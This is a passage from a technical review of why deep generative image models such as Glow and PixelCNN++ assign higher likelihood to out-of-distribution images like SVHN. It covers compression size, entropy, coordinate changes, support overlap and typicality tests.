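*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) shows how loose such a bound can be. An average CIFAR-10 image took 5.87 bits per dimension in PNG, 4.19 in FLIF and 3.25 with the paper's own compressor, which is built on a small neural network. The last figure excludes the 2.75 megabytes needed to store the network, which would add only about 0.12 bits per dimension when spread over the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. Nobody knows how much smaller a better compressor could make these images.

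Vitányi defends the use of compressors by assuming that natural data contain mostly regularities that a good compressor can find, and no hidden constructions like the digits of $\pi$. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes the same limitation, that standard compressors cannot handle pseudo-random patterns.

The Noise images of Serrà and colleagues very probably have a Kolmogorov complexity close to zero. Software normally draws such pixels from a pseudo-random generator, so a short program and its seed would reproduce all 40,000 images exactly. Yet no ordinary compressor can shrink them, and PixelCNN++ gave them the lowest likelihood of all. Likelihood might therefore track compressed size, which depends on the regularities a particular compressor can exploit, rather than the Kolmogorov complexity that motivates the measure.

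### How closely likelihood follows file size

A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 assigns the highest average likelihood to Constant, followed in descending order by Omniglot (handwritten characters), MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 itself, CIFAR-100, CelebA, FaceScrub (celebrity faces), TinyImageNet and TrafficSign (German road signs), which are level with each other, and finally Noise. Of the five sets above CIFAR-10, all but SVHN consist of plain colour or of grey shapes on an empty background.

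The order of the averages is more trustworthy than their values. CIFAR-10 gets 2.21 bits per dimension, whereas the published score of PixelCNN++ is 2.92 and Zhang and colleagues got 3.12 from an ordinary PixelCNN. A score of 2.21 would even be better than the 2.50 that a diffusion model reached in 2025. The paper may have reported nats as bits, since 2.21 nats is 3.19 bits, but nothing in it confirms this or rules it out. If every average is off by the same factor, the order doesn't change, and neither do the correlations and AUROCs that follow.

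Serrà and colleagues pooled the images of all the data sets and computed Pearson's correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood, for each model and each training set:

| Compressor | Glow, CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | Glow, FashionMNIST | PixelCNN++, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | -0.94 | -0.96 | -0.77 | -0.77 |
| JPEG2000 | -0.90 | -0.94 | -0.75 | -0.77 |
| FLIF | -0.90 | -0.94 | -0.77 | -0.78 |

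Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in likelihood that a linear fit to compressed size explains. That share is 81 to 92% for the models trained on CIFAR-10, but only 56 to 61% for those trained on FashionMNIST. Compressed size does not depend on the training data, so the drop means that the training data also affect likelihood.

The most direct comparison is with a detector that uses no neural network and treats larger compressed files as more suspicious. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, its AUROC is 0.077, almost the same as the 0.083 for the likelihoods of both Glow and PixelCNN++. The paper labels the file sizes as PNG, but a neighbouring column matches the paper's FLIF results digit for digit, so the compressor was probably FLIF. Serrà and colleagues then subtracted compressed size from the model's score, which gives a type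 of likelihood-ratio detector.

A pooled correlation can make an explanation look better than it is, though. Constant and Noise sit at opposite ends of both scales, and a few extreme groups can produce a correlation above 0.9 even if the data sets between them show no consistent order. The six sets of colour photographs other than SVHN (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CelebA, FaceScrub, TinyImageNet and TrafficSign) show no sign of a relation, although six data sets are very few. Ranking them by the AUROC of compressed size and by the AUROC of likelihood gives a rank correlation of about 0.09 for Glow and -0.09 for PixelCNN++. The relation is strong again between individual pictures from one data set. Lu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between simplicity, measured by JPEG size, and PixelCNN++ likelihood on CIFAR-10 test images.

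Diffusion models, which Serrà and colleagues did not test, also assign higher likelihood to simpler images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that steers towards images of high density. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurred pictures, depending on the noise level at which the steering began, although the training data contained no drawings. On a set of portrait photographs, they found a 97% correlation between the model's likelihood and the amount of information in the image, measured by PNG size. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that complexity strongly affects the parts of the likelihood bound that come from low noise levels, where only fine detail is missing. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025), an ImageNet model generated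 12,000 images, and those with the highest likelihood were simple and had clean backgrounds.

Simple inputs can also get high likelihoods in data other than images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that, in recordings of brain activity, completely flat segments get the highest likelihoods and high-amplitude artefacts get particularly low likelihoods.

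### Pooled noise

Pooling noise by a factor $k$ makes it simpler but also divides its variance by $k^2$, so the rising likelihood in Serrà and colleagues' experiment fits both explanations. The experiment is more useful with CIFAR-10 as a fixed point of comparison, which results from Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) make possible. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, they repeated the pooling with a PixelCNN++ and five flows, including the constant-volume Glow for which Nalisnick and colleagues had derived their variance formula. In that Glow, likelihood depends only on how far an image lands from the centre of the noise space. CIFAR-10 images normally land at a distance of about 55. Noise pooled over 2×2 blocks landed so far out that Osada and colleagues left it off their plots, which stop at 100. The variance of this noise is 0.021, a third of CIFAR-10's,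 so the formula predicts a higher likelihood than for CIFAR-10, but the model gave it a far lower one.

The PixelCNN++ results agree once their direction is reversed. Osada and colleagues list an AUROC of 83% for CIFAR-10 to SVHN and 2% for SVHN to CIFAR-10, the opposite of what everyone else finds with plain likelihood. They most likely treated high likelihood as the sign of an unfamiliar image. The table below reverses their figures, so an AUROC near 1 means the pooled noise nearly always has lower likelihood than CIFAR-10. The information column gives an estimate based on the entropy of the block averages. For example, an image of 2×2 blocks holds only 768 separate numbers of roughly 7.3 bits each.

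| Block size | Variance per pixel value | Information, bits per dimension | AUROC, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.021 | 1.8 | 1.000 |
| 4×4 | 0.0052 | 0.39 | 0.635 |
| 8×8 | 0.0013 | 0.08 | 0.011 |
| 16×16 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.000 |
| 32×32 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Variance does not explain the first two rows, where the pooled noise varies much less than CIFAR-10 but still tends to get lower likelihood. Kolmogorov complexity does not explain them either. A picture of 4×4 blocks contains about 0.4 bits per dimension, a small fraction of what any known model needs for a photograph, but PixelCNN++ gives it a lower likelihood than a CIFAR-10 picture in almost two-thirds of comparisons. A short program could exploit the repetition inside each block, but a network trained on photographs, which seldom jump to an unrelated colour every four pixels, evidently exploits little of it.

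Osada and colleagues also changed the complexity of real pictures. They took 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images and either pooled them, which makes them simpler, or covered parts of them with small patches of weak noise. As complexity fell, the images moved towards the centre of the noise space in all five flows. In the three flows whose volume term can vary, that term also rose, so both parts of the log-likelihood were higher for the simpler pictures.

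For this they propose a mechanism, in which simple images are drawn to the dense centre. They sampled points in a small ball around an image's position in Glow's noise space, turned them back into images and measured how far these scattered around the original. The mean squared scatter grew roughly exponentially with the JPEG2000 size. Combining this with Markov's inequality gives

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{\Lambda^2}\,(1 - P) \le c\, e^{L(x)}$$

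where $\Lambda$ is the greatest local stretch of the flow, $c$ is a constant, and $P$ is the probability of landing within $\epsilon$ of the image's position. A simpler image makes the right-hand side smaller. Osada and colleagues infer that $P$ must rise, which would put the image in a denser region. But a larger stretch $\Lambda$ satisfies the inequality just as well. In their proof, moreover, $P$ refers only to points drawn from the small ball, so it does not indicate where the ball lies. The scatter measurement is better evidence for strong stretching around simple images, which raises the volume term. That fits a result of Lu and colleagues, who found that Glow's ranking of CIFAR-10 test images follows the volume term almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.9975.

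### Traffic signs and faces

If likelihood only measured compressed size, any data set that compresses better than CIFAR-10 would get higher likelihood. Four of Serrà and colleagues' data sets are exceptions, though CIFAR-100 only narrowly. In the table, a value below 0.5 in the second column means the images compress better than CIFAR-10, and a value above 0.5 in the other two columns means they get lower likelihood.

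| Images | AUROC, compressed size | AUROC, Glow | AUROC, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficSign | 0.356 | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| CelebA | 0.414 | 0.621 | 0.624 |
| FaceScrub | 0.452 | 0.646 | 0.643 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.483 | 0.582 | 0.526 |

Some of the excess over 0.5 in the Glow column comes from overfitting. Serrà and colleagues compared each data set with CIFAR-10's training images, and even CIFAR-10's own test images scored 0.564 with Glow. With PixelCNN++, the test images scored 0.506. The traffic signs and both sets of faces still stand out almost as much under that model, but CIFAR-100 is barely an exception.

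CelebA is a doubtful exception for another reason. Serrà and colleagues shrank the aligned portraits to 32×32 pixels, whereas Zhang and colleagues first cropped them to the central 150 pixels, which removes much of the background. The cropped portraits compressed worse than CIFAR-10 in all four conventional formats that Zhang and colleagues tried (4.44 bits per dimension against 4.19 in FLIF, for example). Their PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10, also gave the portraits lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images (3.33 bits per dimension against 3.12). With that crop, CelebA fits the complexity explanation. FaceScrub may be equally sensitive to cropping, since its compressed sizes are already close to CIFAR-10's.

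Input complexity explains the traffic sign results less well. A random sign makes a larger file than a random CIFAR-10 picture only about 36% of the time, but it has the lower likelihood about 60% of the time. Signs are usually simpler, which should raise their likelihood, but something else more than cancels the gain. A natural explanation is that road signs are unfamiliar to a model of animals and vehicles, which is what the threshold rule was meant to detect. The same penalty may exist for SVHN but be too small to matter compared with the gain from simplicity.

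### The trained network as a general compressor

A model's score in bits per dimension can be read as a file size, so a correlation between likelihood and PNG size means that the model and PNG tend to compress the same images well. This restates the puzzle more than it explains it, because it doesn't show why two such different compressors give similar results. Engineers designed PNG and FLIF to work on all kinds of images, whereas training a density model shortens the code for only one data set, and the training objective has no term for house numbers or blank rectangles.

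Zhang and colleagues' measurements give an idea of how general the trained compressor is. They trained their small network once on CIFAR-10 and once on ImageNet32, which is ImageNet reduced to 32×32 pixels, and compressed the same four data sets with each. All figures are in bits per dimension:

| Images | PNG | FLIF | Network trained on CIFAR-10 | Network trained on ImageNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
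| SVHN | 5.68 | 2.93 | 2.13 | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.87 | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.51 |
| CelebA | 6.62 | 4.44 | 3.35 | 3.43 |
| ImageNet32 | 6.58 | 4.52 | 4.02 | 3.82 |

The network trained on CIFAR-10 uses fewer bits than FLIF on all four datasets, including the three it wasn't trained on. Each network has an advantage on its own training distribution, of 0.26 bits for CIFAR-10 and 0.20 for ImageNet32. But both networks need over one bit less for SVHN's house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, so the choice of training data matters much less than the kind of image. Average PNG sizes are nearly the same for SVHN and CIFAR-10, yet PNG sizes gave the strongest correlations with likelihood for the models trained on CIFAR-10. This is another hint that Constant and Noise accounted for much of these correlations.

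Zhang and colleagues conjecture that images of all kinds share local features and that these features dominate the likelihood. Complexity alone cannot explain why a network trained only on animals and vehicles finds a short code for a house number but misses the far shorter one for a grid of random blocks, because complexity describes the images and not the training.

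## Entropy, and whether a perfect model would fail too

A model's average log-likelihood on a data set splits exactly into a term that depends only on the images and a term that also depends on the model. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) used this split to argue that even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could assign higher likelihoods to SVHN. Others reply that a perfect model would assign zero probability to SVHN's images of house numbers.

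Write $P$ for the distribution of the training images, $Q$ for that of the unfamiliar images and $p$ for the trained model. The formula that related KL divergence to the average log-likelihood of the training data holds for any other data too. Rearranging it for $Q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)$$

The same holds with $P$ in place of $Q$. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap between the two data sets:

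$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The threshold rule needs this gap to be positive. For a perfect model, $p = P$ and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)$ is zero, so the gap is negative whenever

$$H(P) - H(Q) > \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

The unfamiliar data get a higher average likelihood than the training data if their entropy is lower by more than the number of extra bits needed to encode them with the wrong model.

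### A perfect model of a Gaussian

This example again uses a perfect model of a standard Gaussian, with unfamiliar data that have the same mean and a variance of 0.25. If $r$ is the variance of $Q$ divided by that of $P$, the KL divergence is $\frac{1}{2}(r - 1 - \ln r)$ and the entropy difference $H(Q) - H(P)$ is $\frac{1}{2}\ln r$. All figures below are in nats per dimension.

| Variance of the model's own data | Variance of the other data | KL divergence | Entropy difference | Gap |
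|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.318 | -0.693 | -0.375 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.807 | +0.693 | +1.5 |

In the first row, the narrower data have the higher average log-likelihood by 0.375, although the model is perfect. In the second row, the roles are swapped and the model's own data score higher by 1.5. The effect therefore goes only one way, as it does with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The logarithms cancel when the two terms are added, which leaves a gap of $(r-1)/2$, so when the means are equal, the narrower Gaussian always has the higher average log-likelihood.

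The average gap can be negative even when most individual images are in the right order. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often the order is wrong. If $\mu$ is the average log-likelihood lead of the unfamiliar data and $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods, a random unfamiliar sample has a higher likelihood than a random familiar one with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example with $D$ independent dimensions, this bound is $1 - 3.78/D$. It is useless for one dimension, where the true probability is 70%, but for 3,072 dimensions it guarantees at least 99.8%.

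Real images show a weaker version of this trend. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, converted images into roughly independent components, kept only some of them, and trained RealNVP flows on the result. The table gives the AUROC for three of the sizes they tried:

| Data pair | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
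|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA to SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| SVHN to CelebA | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

Using more components makes the failures worse and the successes better, as expected if each dimension adds a little evidence in the same direction. But dropping components also removes part of the image, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions.

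### Entropy as a floor

KL divergence is never negative, so on average no model can encode a data set in fewer bits than its entropy. Nobody knows the entropy of CIFAR-10 or SVHN, but any model's score is an upper limit on it. These limits let us split up the scores of Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The SVHN limit below comes from their Glow trained on SVHN, and the CIFAR-10 limit comes from Shen and colleagues' diffusion model. All figures are in bits per dimension.

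| Input | Glow's score | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single grey square | 0.589 | 0 | 0.589 |
| SVHN test images | 2.389 | at most 2.057 | at least 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 | at most 2.50 | at least 0.96 |
| Random pixels, if uniform | 15.773 | 8 | 7.773 |

Kim and Yoon treat $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)$ as small for a well-fitted model. For this Glow it is at least 0.96, almost as large as SVHN's lead of 1.075, so the old result is poor evidence about perfect models. But better fit has not removed the lead. The small network that Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh trained on CIFAR-10 needed fewer bits than Glow for both data sets, and SVHN's lead was slightly wider.

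Variance and complexity both affect the likelihood through the entropy. A Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has entropy $\frac{1}{2}\ln\big((2\pi e)^D \det \Sigma\big)$, and the determinant shrinks when the pixels vary less or are more strongly correlated. Halving the standard deviation of one pixel lowers the entropy by 0.69 nats. Giving two independent pixels a correlation of 0.99 lowers it by 1.96 nats without changing either variance. Because of this effect of correlation, Constant and Noise images can have equal variances but entropies of about 0.008 and 8 bits per dimension, respectively.

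The link with complexity is an inequality, which *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives for any distribution that a program can compute:

$$H(P) \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\,K(x) \;\le\; H(P) + K(P) + \text{constant}$$

Here $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of an image, defined so that no program is the beginning of another, and $K(P)$ is the complexity of the distribution itself. The left half means that a data set whose images have short descriptions must have low entropy. The right half is useful only if the distribution is simple. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives an extreme example, a distribution that always produces the same incompressible string. Its entropy is zero, but the average complexity of its outputs exceeds the string's length.

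The same exception shows a weakness in the entropy explanation. Entropy is a property of a distribution, but the model scores each image without access to the distribution it came from. If $Q$ consists of a single photograph of a house number, that photograph's likelihood is the same as before, but the entropy is now zero and the KL divergence accounts for the whole score. The identity is therefore correct for averages, but it doesn't explain why the network assigns a high likelihood to a particular house number.

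Entropy does explain why noise restores detection. Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to $Q$ gives a noisier distribution whose entropy is at least

$$\frac{D}{2}\ln\!\big(e^{2H(Q)/D} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big)$$

Kim and Yoon subtract $H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)$, the model's average score on its own data, to get a lower bound on the gap. For Glow on CIFAR-10 this average is 3.464 bits, so the noise alone makes the bound positive once $\sigma$ passes about 2.7 grey levels, or 0.0104 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection recovered at close to this noise level in their experiment. The guarantee holds for any images, even plain rectangles, because no model can predict independent noise.

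High entropy forces a low average likelihood, but low entropy doesn't guarantee a high one. Noise pooled over 4×4 blocks has very low entropy, yet PixelCNN++ usually gave it lower likelihood than CIFAR-10. For SVHN to get a higher average likelihood than CIFAR-10, the network's average negative log-likelihood on SVHN must also be close to its minimum, which is SVHN's entropy. Only the KL term measures that gap.

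### Densities change with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, also argue that a perfect model can fail, for a reason unrelated to entropy or high dimension. An image file is one of many possible representations of a scene. Converting it into another with an invertible function $f$ loses no information, so they hold that a detector with unlimited data should classify both the same way. But the conversion can change the density, which by the change-of-variables formula falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

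This freedom is nearly unlimited. For any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive minimum, there is a map that gives the image of each point $x$ the density $s(x)$. The map keeps every coordinate except the last, which it replaces with the integral of $p_X/s$ along that coordinate. This stretches space by $p_X/s$ at each point, so the new density is $p_X$ divided by $p_X/s$, which is $s$. A second construction swaps the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A flow that maps images to perfect Gaussian noise therefore does not guarantee which images land in the high-density region.

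Le Lan and Dinh also built an example from coloured pixels, nearly all of which are shades of black spread over a cube with sides of 10 units in colour space. About one pixel in a thousand is white, confined to a cube with sides of 1 unit, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. White stands out to the eye, but its cube has a thousandth of the volume of the black one, so black and white have the same density and the threshold rule rejects only the dark grey.

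In the entropy identity, the KL divergence is the same in all coordinates, but a change of coordinates $f$ changes the entropy of a continuous distribution by the average of $\log|\det \partial f/\partial x|$. In the Gaussian example, if we replace each value $x$ by its percentile under the standard Gaussian, the model's own data become uniform between 0 and 1. The KL divergence is still 0.318, but $H(P)$ is now 0 and $H(Q)$ is -0.318, so the gap is zero and the narrower data no longer have a higher average log-likelihood. A map that stretched the centre still more would give the model's own data the higher average.

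This refutes the idea that a correct density is enough to identify anomalies. It is less useful for explaining the 2018 result because it doesn't predict any particular ranking. The experiments all use ordinary pixel values, so we still need to explain why images of house numbers get higher likelihoods in those coordinates.

### Probabilities for whole-number pixels

Pixels in image files are integers, and a model such as PixelCNN gives each possible image a probability. Storing every brightness on a different scale with 256 distinct steps would not change any image's probability. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete images, and that a change of coordinates does not affect the probabilities of whole regions. PixelCNN still shows the reversal, so the coordinate problem cannot be the only cause.

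Flows are closer to this case than they seem. Theis and colleagues described a matching discrete model, in which the probability of an image is the flow's density integrated over all the noise that could be added to the image. *PixelCNN++* (2017) reported 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 with discrete probabilities and 3.11 for the same kind of model with a continuous density. Using a density therefore made the result worse by 0.19 bits per dimension, which is far smaller than SVHN's lead.

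The entropy identity also holds for discrete images, with sums in place of integrals. Their entropy is never negative and can be read directly as a number of bits.

The choice of steps is still somewhat arbitrary. Le Lan and Dinh point out that inputs with nearly the same meaning may count as identical or distinct depending on how they are divided into categories. For example, if pixels were rounded to 16 levels instead of 256, the faint noise that pushed SVHN's likelihood below CIFAR-10's would leave about nine in ten values unchanged.

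### Whether the two data sets overlap

So far we have assumed that a perfect model gives SVHN some probability. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume that $P$ and $Q$ have the same support, the set of inputs that can occur. Kim and Yoon assume "without loss of generality" that the KL divergences exist. But if CIFAR-10's true distribution never produces a house number, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is infinite and no difference in entropy can outweigh it. A perfect model would then give every house number zero density, and changing coordinates could not make that density positive.

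Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) take this view in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* and blame estimation error. They believe that sampling from the real CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, though they admit that nobody can test this. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede the point about infinite KL divergence and accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

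Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath call overlap implausible, and argue that if it did occur, no detector could be perfect and a wrong model could detect unfamiliar images better than the right one. They demonstrated the second effect by treating a published Glow as the true distribution and training another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The new model was clearly worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it separated those samples from CelebA portraits slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

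Neither consequence is strong evidence against overlap. The unavoidable error could be too small to notice, and real detectors are not perfect anyway. A wrong model can outperform a perfect one because the best test between two known distributions uses the ratio of their densities, and an error can by chance bring the model's likelihoods closer to that ratio.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the images makes both densities positive everywhere. This is true, but the entropy argument still fails. Suppose a house number differs from every CIFAR-10 picture by at least 20 grey levels in a typical pixel, and the noise has a standard deviation of one level. The house number then has a positive density, but its negative log-likelihood is about 290 bits per dimension. CIFAR-10's entropy is at most 2.50 bits per dimension, so a perfect model's likelihoods would still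 easily separate the house number from CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Large errors and tiny ones

A model can assign high density to regions with almost no data because it has the wrong form. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, fit a single Gaussian to data from two narrow Gaussians, centred at -1 and 1, each with variance 0.01. The best fit has mean 0 and variance of about 1, so its density peaks at 0, which is ten of the narrow Gaussians' standard deviations from either centre. The model's density at 0 is about 1.6 times its density at those centres.

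The misfit here is large, about 1.6 nats in a single dimension, and anyone who knew the entropy of the data would notice it at once. But the entropy of image data is unknown, and Song and colleagues point out that we can therefore never check that $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)$ is close to zero.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that a far smaller error is enough. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million items, and the model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 items that never occur. Each real item then has probability $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ and each impossible item has $10^{-6}$, so the impossible items rank higher, although the average log-likelihood of real data drops by only 0.01 nats. With only 100 impossible items, a drop of 0.0001 nats is enough.

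The numbers are even more lopsided for images. Suppose we mix a perfect model of CIFAR-10 with a Glow trained on SVHN, and give the Glow a weight of $2^{-100}$. CIFAR-10 images then need about $10^{-30}$ more bits each, which no experiment could detect, and nobody would ever see the mixture generate a house number. But a house number now needs at most 100 bits more than under the SVHN model, or 0.03 bits per dimension. House numbers therefore average at most 2.09 bits per dimension. If CIFAR-10's entropy is any higher than that, this nearly perfect model reverses the perfect model's ranking and gives house numbers the higher likelihood on average.

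Ordinary training does little to prevent the reversal, because its objective averages over training images only. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained a PixelCNN++ with an extra penalty on the likelihood of OOD images, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with a flow. The model learned to give those images low likelihood while keeping the likelihood of its own data high. Standard networks can therefore avoid the reversal, but ordinary training does not produce this result.

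Estimation error explains how a model could favour SVHN, but it doesn't explain why unrelated networks all make the same mistake. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath suggest that smooth images are easier to favour because there are far fewer of them than textured ones, so a small amount of misplaced probability raises the likelihood of each one more. They also suspect that the convolutional layers in most image networks contribute.

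### One house number in a trillion

Wang and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution and drew 80,000 samples from it. To make outliers, they set half of the VAE's random code to zero, which they expected to give images of unusually high density. The VAE ranked these outliers higher than ordinary samples, and so did a PixelCNN++ trained on the samples. An energy-based model, which learns an unnormalized density, separated the two groups much less clearly. So a model can assign high likelihood to outliers because the true density is high there, and a model that does not may be wrong. However, the outliers came from the same VAE, so they overlapped with the training distribution by design.

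For real data, overlap does not have to be large to matter. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pictures in the true CIFAR-10 distribution are house numbers of the SVHN kind. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \text{ bits per image}$$

If one picture in a trillion is a house number, this limit is 40 bits, or 0.013 bits per dimension. A perfect model would then assign higher likelihood to SVHN on average if SVHN's entropy were lower than CIFAR-10's by more than that. The real difference is probably much larger, although the published scores give only upper bounds on the two entropies.

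People selected the CIFAR-10 pictures by hand from a huge collection, and they could have let in a house number by mistake. A rate of exactly zero seems harder to believe than one in a trillion. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath would have to rule out such mistakes entirely, and 60,000 pictures are too few to do that. A model that gives house numbers a trillionth of its probability is correct if the mistakes happen at that rate and has made an estimation error if they never happen, though its likelihoods are the same either way.

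In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) accept that the data sets do not overlap. They still expect a good model to give unfamiliar images higher likelihood than familiar ones, because a region can have very high density while containing almost no probability.

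## High density with little probability: typical sets and intrinsic dimension

The probability that a generative model produces an image from a given region is the region's average density multiplied by its volume. In thousands of dimensions, volumes differ enough to outweigh even huge differences in density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that this is why a CIFAR-10 model can assign higher density to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images and still never generate anything that looks like a house number.

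### Samples that avoid the peak

Take a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has. Its density is highest at the origin and falls with the distance $r$ as $e^{-r^2/2}$. The volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ grows as $r^{3071}$, so the probability of finding a sample at that distance is proportional to

$$r^{D-1}\,e^{-r^2/2}, \qquad D = 3072$$

In a standard Gaussian with $D = 3072$ dimensions, going from a distance of 50 from the origin to 55.4 lowers the density by a factor of about $e^{286}$, but the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows by about $e^{316}$, so samples are about $e^{30}$ times more common at the larger distance. The product of density and shell volume peaks near $\sqrt{D} \approx 55.4$, and more than 99.99% of samples lie within 3 units of that distance. The density at the origin is about $e^{1536}$ times higher than at a typical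 sample, but in practice no samples fall near the origin. If the mean of such a Gaussian is a plain grey picture, that picture has the highest density of any image, but every sample looks like static.

Information theorists call the region where samples fall the typical set. The usual definition is the set of points whose negative log-density is within a small $\epsilon$ of the entropy. For the standard Gaussian this condition becomes $\frac{1}{2}\big|D - \|x\|^2\big| \le \epsilon$, which describes a thin shell of radius $\sqrt{D}$ and excludes the peak.

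Glow's density at a typical house number was about $2^{3300}$ times its density at a typical CIFAR-10 picture. For house numbers to be rarer than CIFAR-10-like pictures in the model's output, the region of image space they occupy must be smaller in volume by more than that factor. This requires only a modest difference in width, because a region about 2.1 times narrower in each of 3,072 directions has a volume $2^{3300}$ times smaller.

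The Gaussian shell explanation does not apply to an ordinary Glow, though. Moving an image from the shell to the exact centre of the noise space would add only 0.72 bits per dimension to its log-likelihood, while SVHN's lead is 1.075 and came from the volume term. If SVHN images are untypical for Glow, it is because of their total likelihood, not because they lie near the centre.

### A typicality test for batches

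Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test that needs only the model's likelihoods. Given a batch of $M$ images, it measures how far their average negative log-likelihood is from the entropy:

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\, -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H \,\right|$$

Nobody can compute the entropy of a deep model exactly, so $\hat H$ estimates it as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. The threshold was the 99th percentile of $\hat\epsilon$ over 50 random batches of size $M$, drawn from familiar images held out of training. The test rejects any batch with a larger $\hat\epsilon$, whether its likelihood is too low or too high.

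The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged, not AUROCs. The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of familiar batches.

| Model and data pair | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet to SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
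| Glow, FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST to NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

NotMNIST is a set of small greyscale images of letters. With ten images per batch, the test detects every batch of house numbers (SVHN). Averaging explains most of this, because the random variation of the mean over $M$ images shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$ while the gap between the data sets stays the same. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods, which doesn't use the theory of typical sets, did about equally well when the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. It detected a fraction 0.44 of batches of two images and 1.00 of batches of ten.

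Versions closer to the theory did worse. A model's typical set is where its own samples fall, so $\hat H$ should be estimated from generated images. With that estimate, Glow's detection rate for NotMNIST in batches of 25 dropped from 1.00 to 0.00. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested for the Gaussian shell directly by measuring each image's distance from the sphere of radius $\sqrt{D}$ in the noise space. This method flagged only 35% of SVHN batches at $M=25$ and none of the MNIST batches. They suggest that a trained flow does not necessarily make the noise vectors Gaussian, and that the volume term contains information missing from the distance.

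### Testing one image at a time

Most applications have to judge a single image. Serrà and colleagues tried the obvious version, which scores each image by the absolute difference between its log-likelihood and the average. With models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

| Images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, two-sided | PixelCNN++, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.024 | 0.963 | 0.987 |
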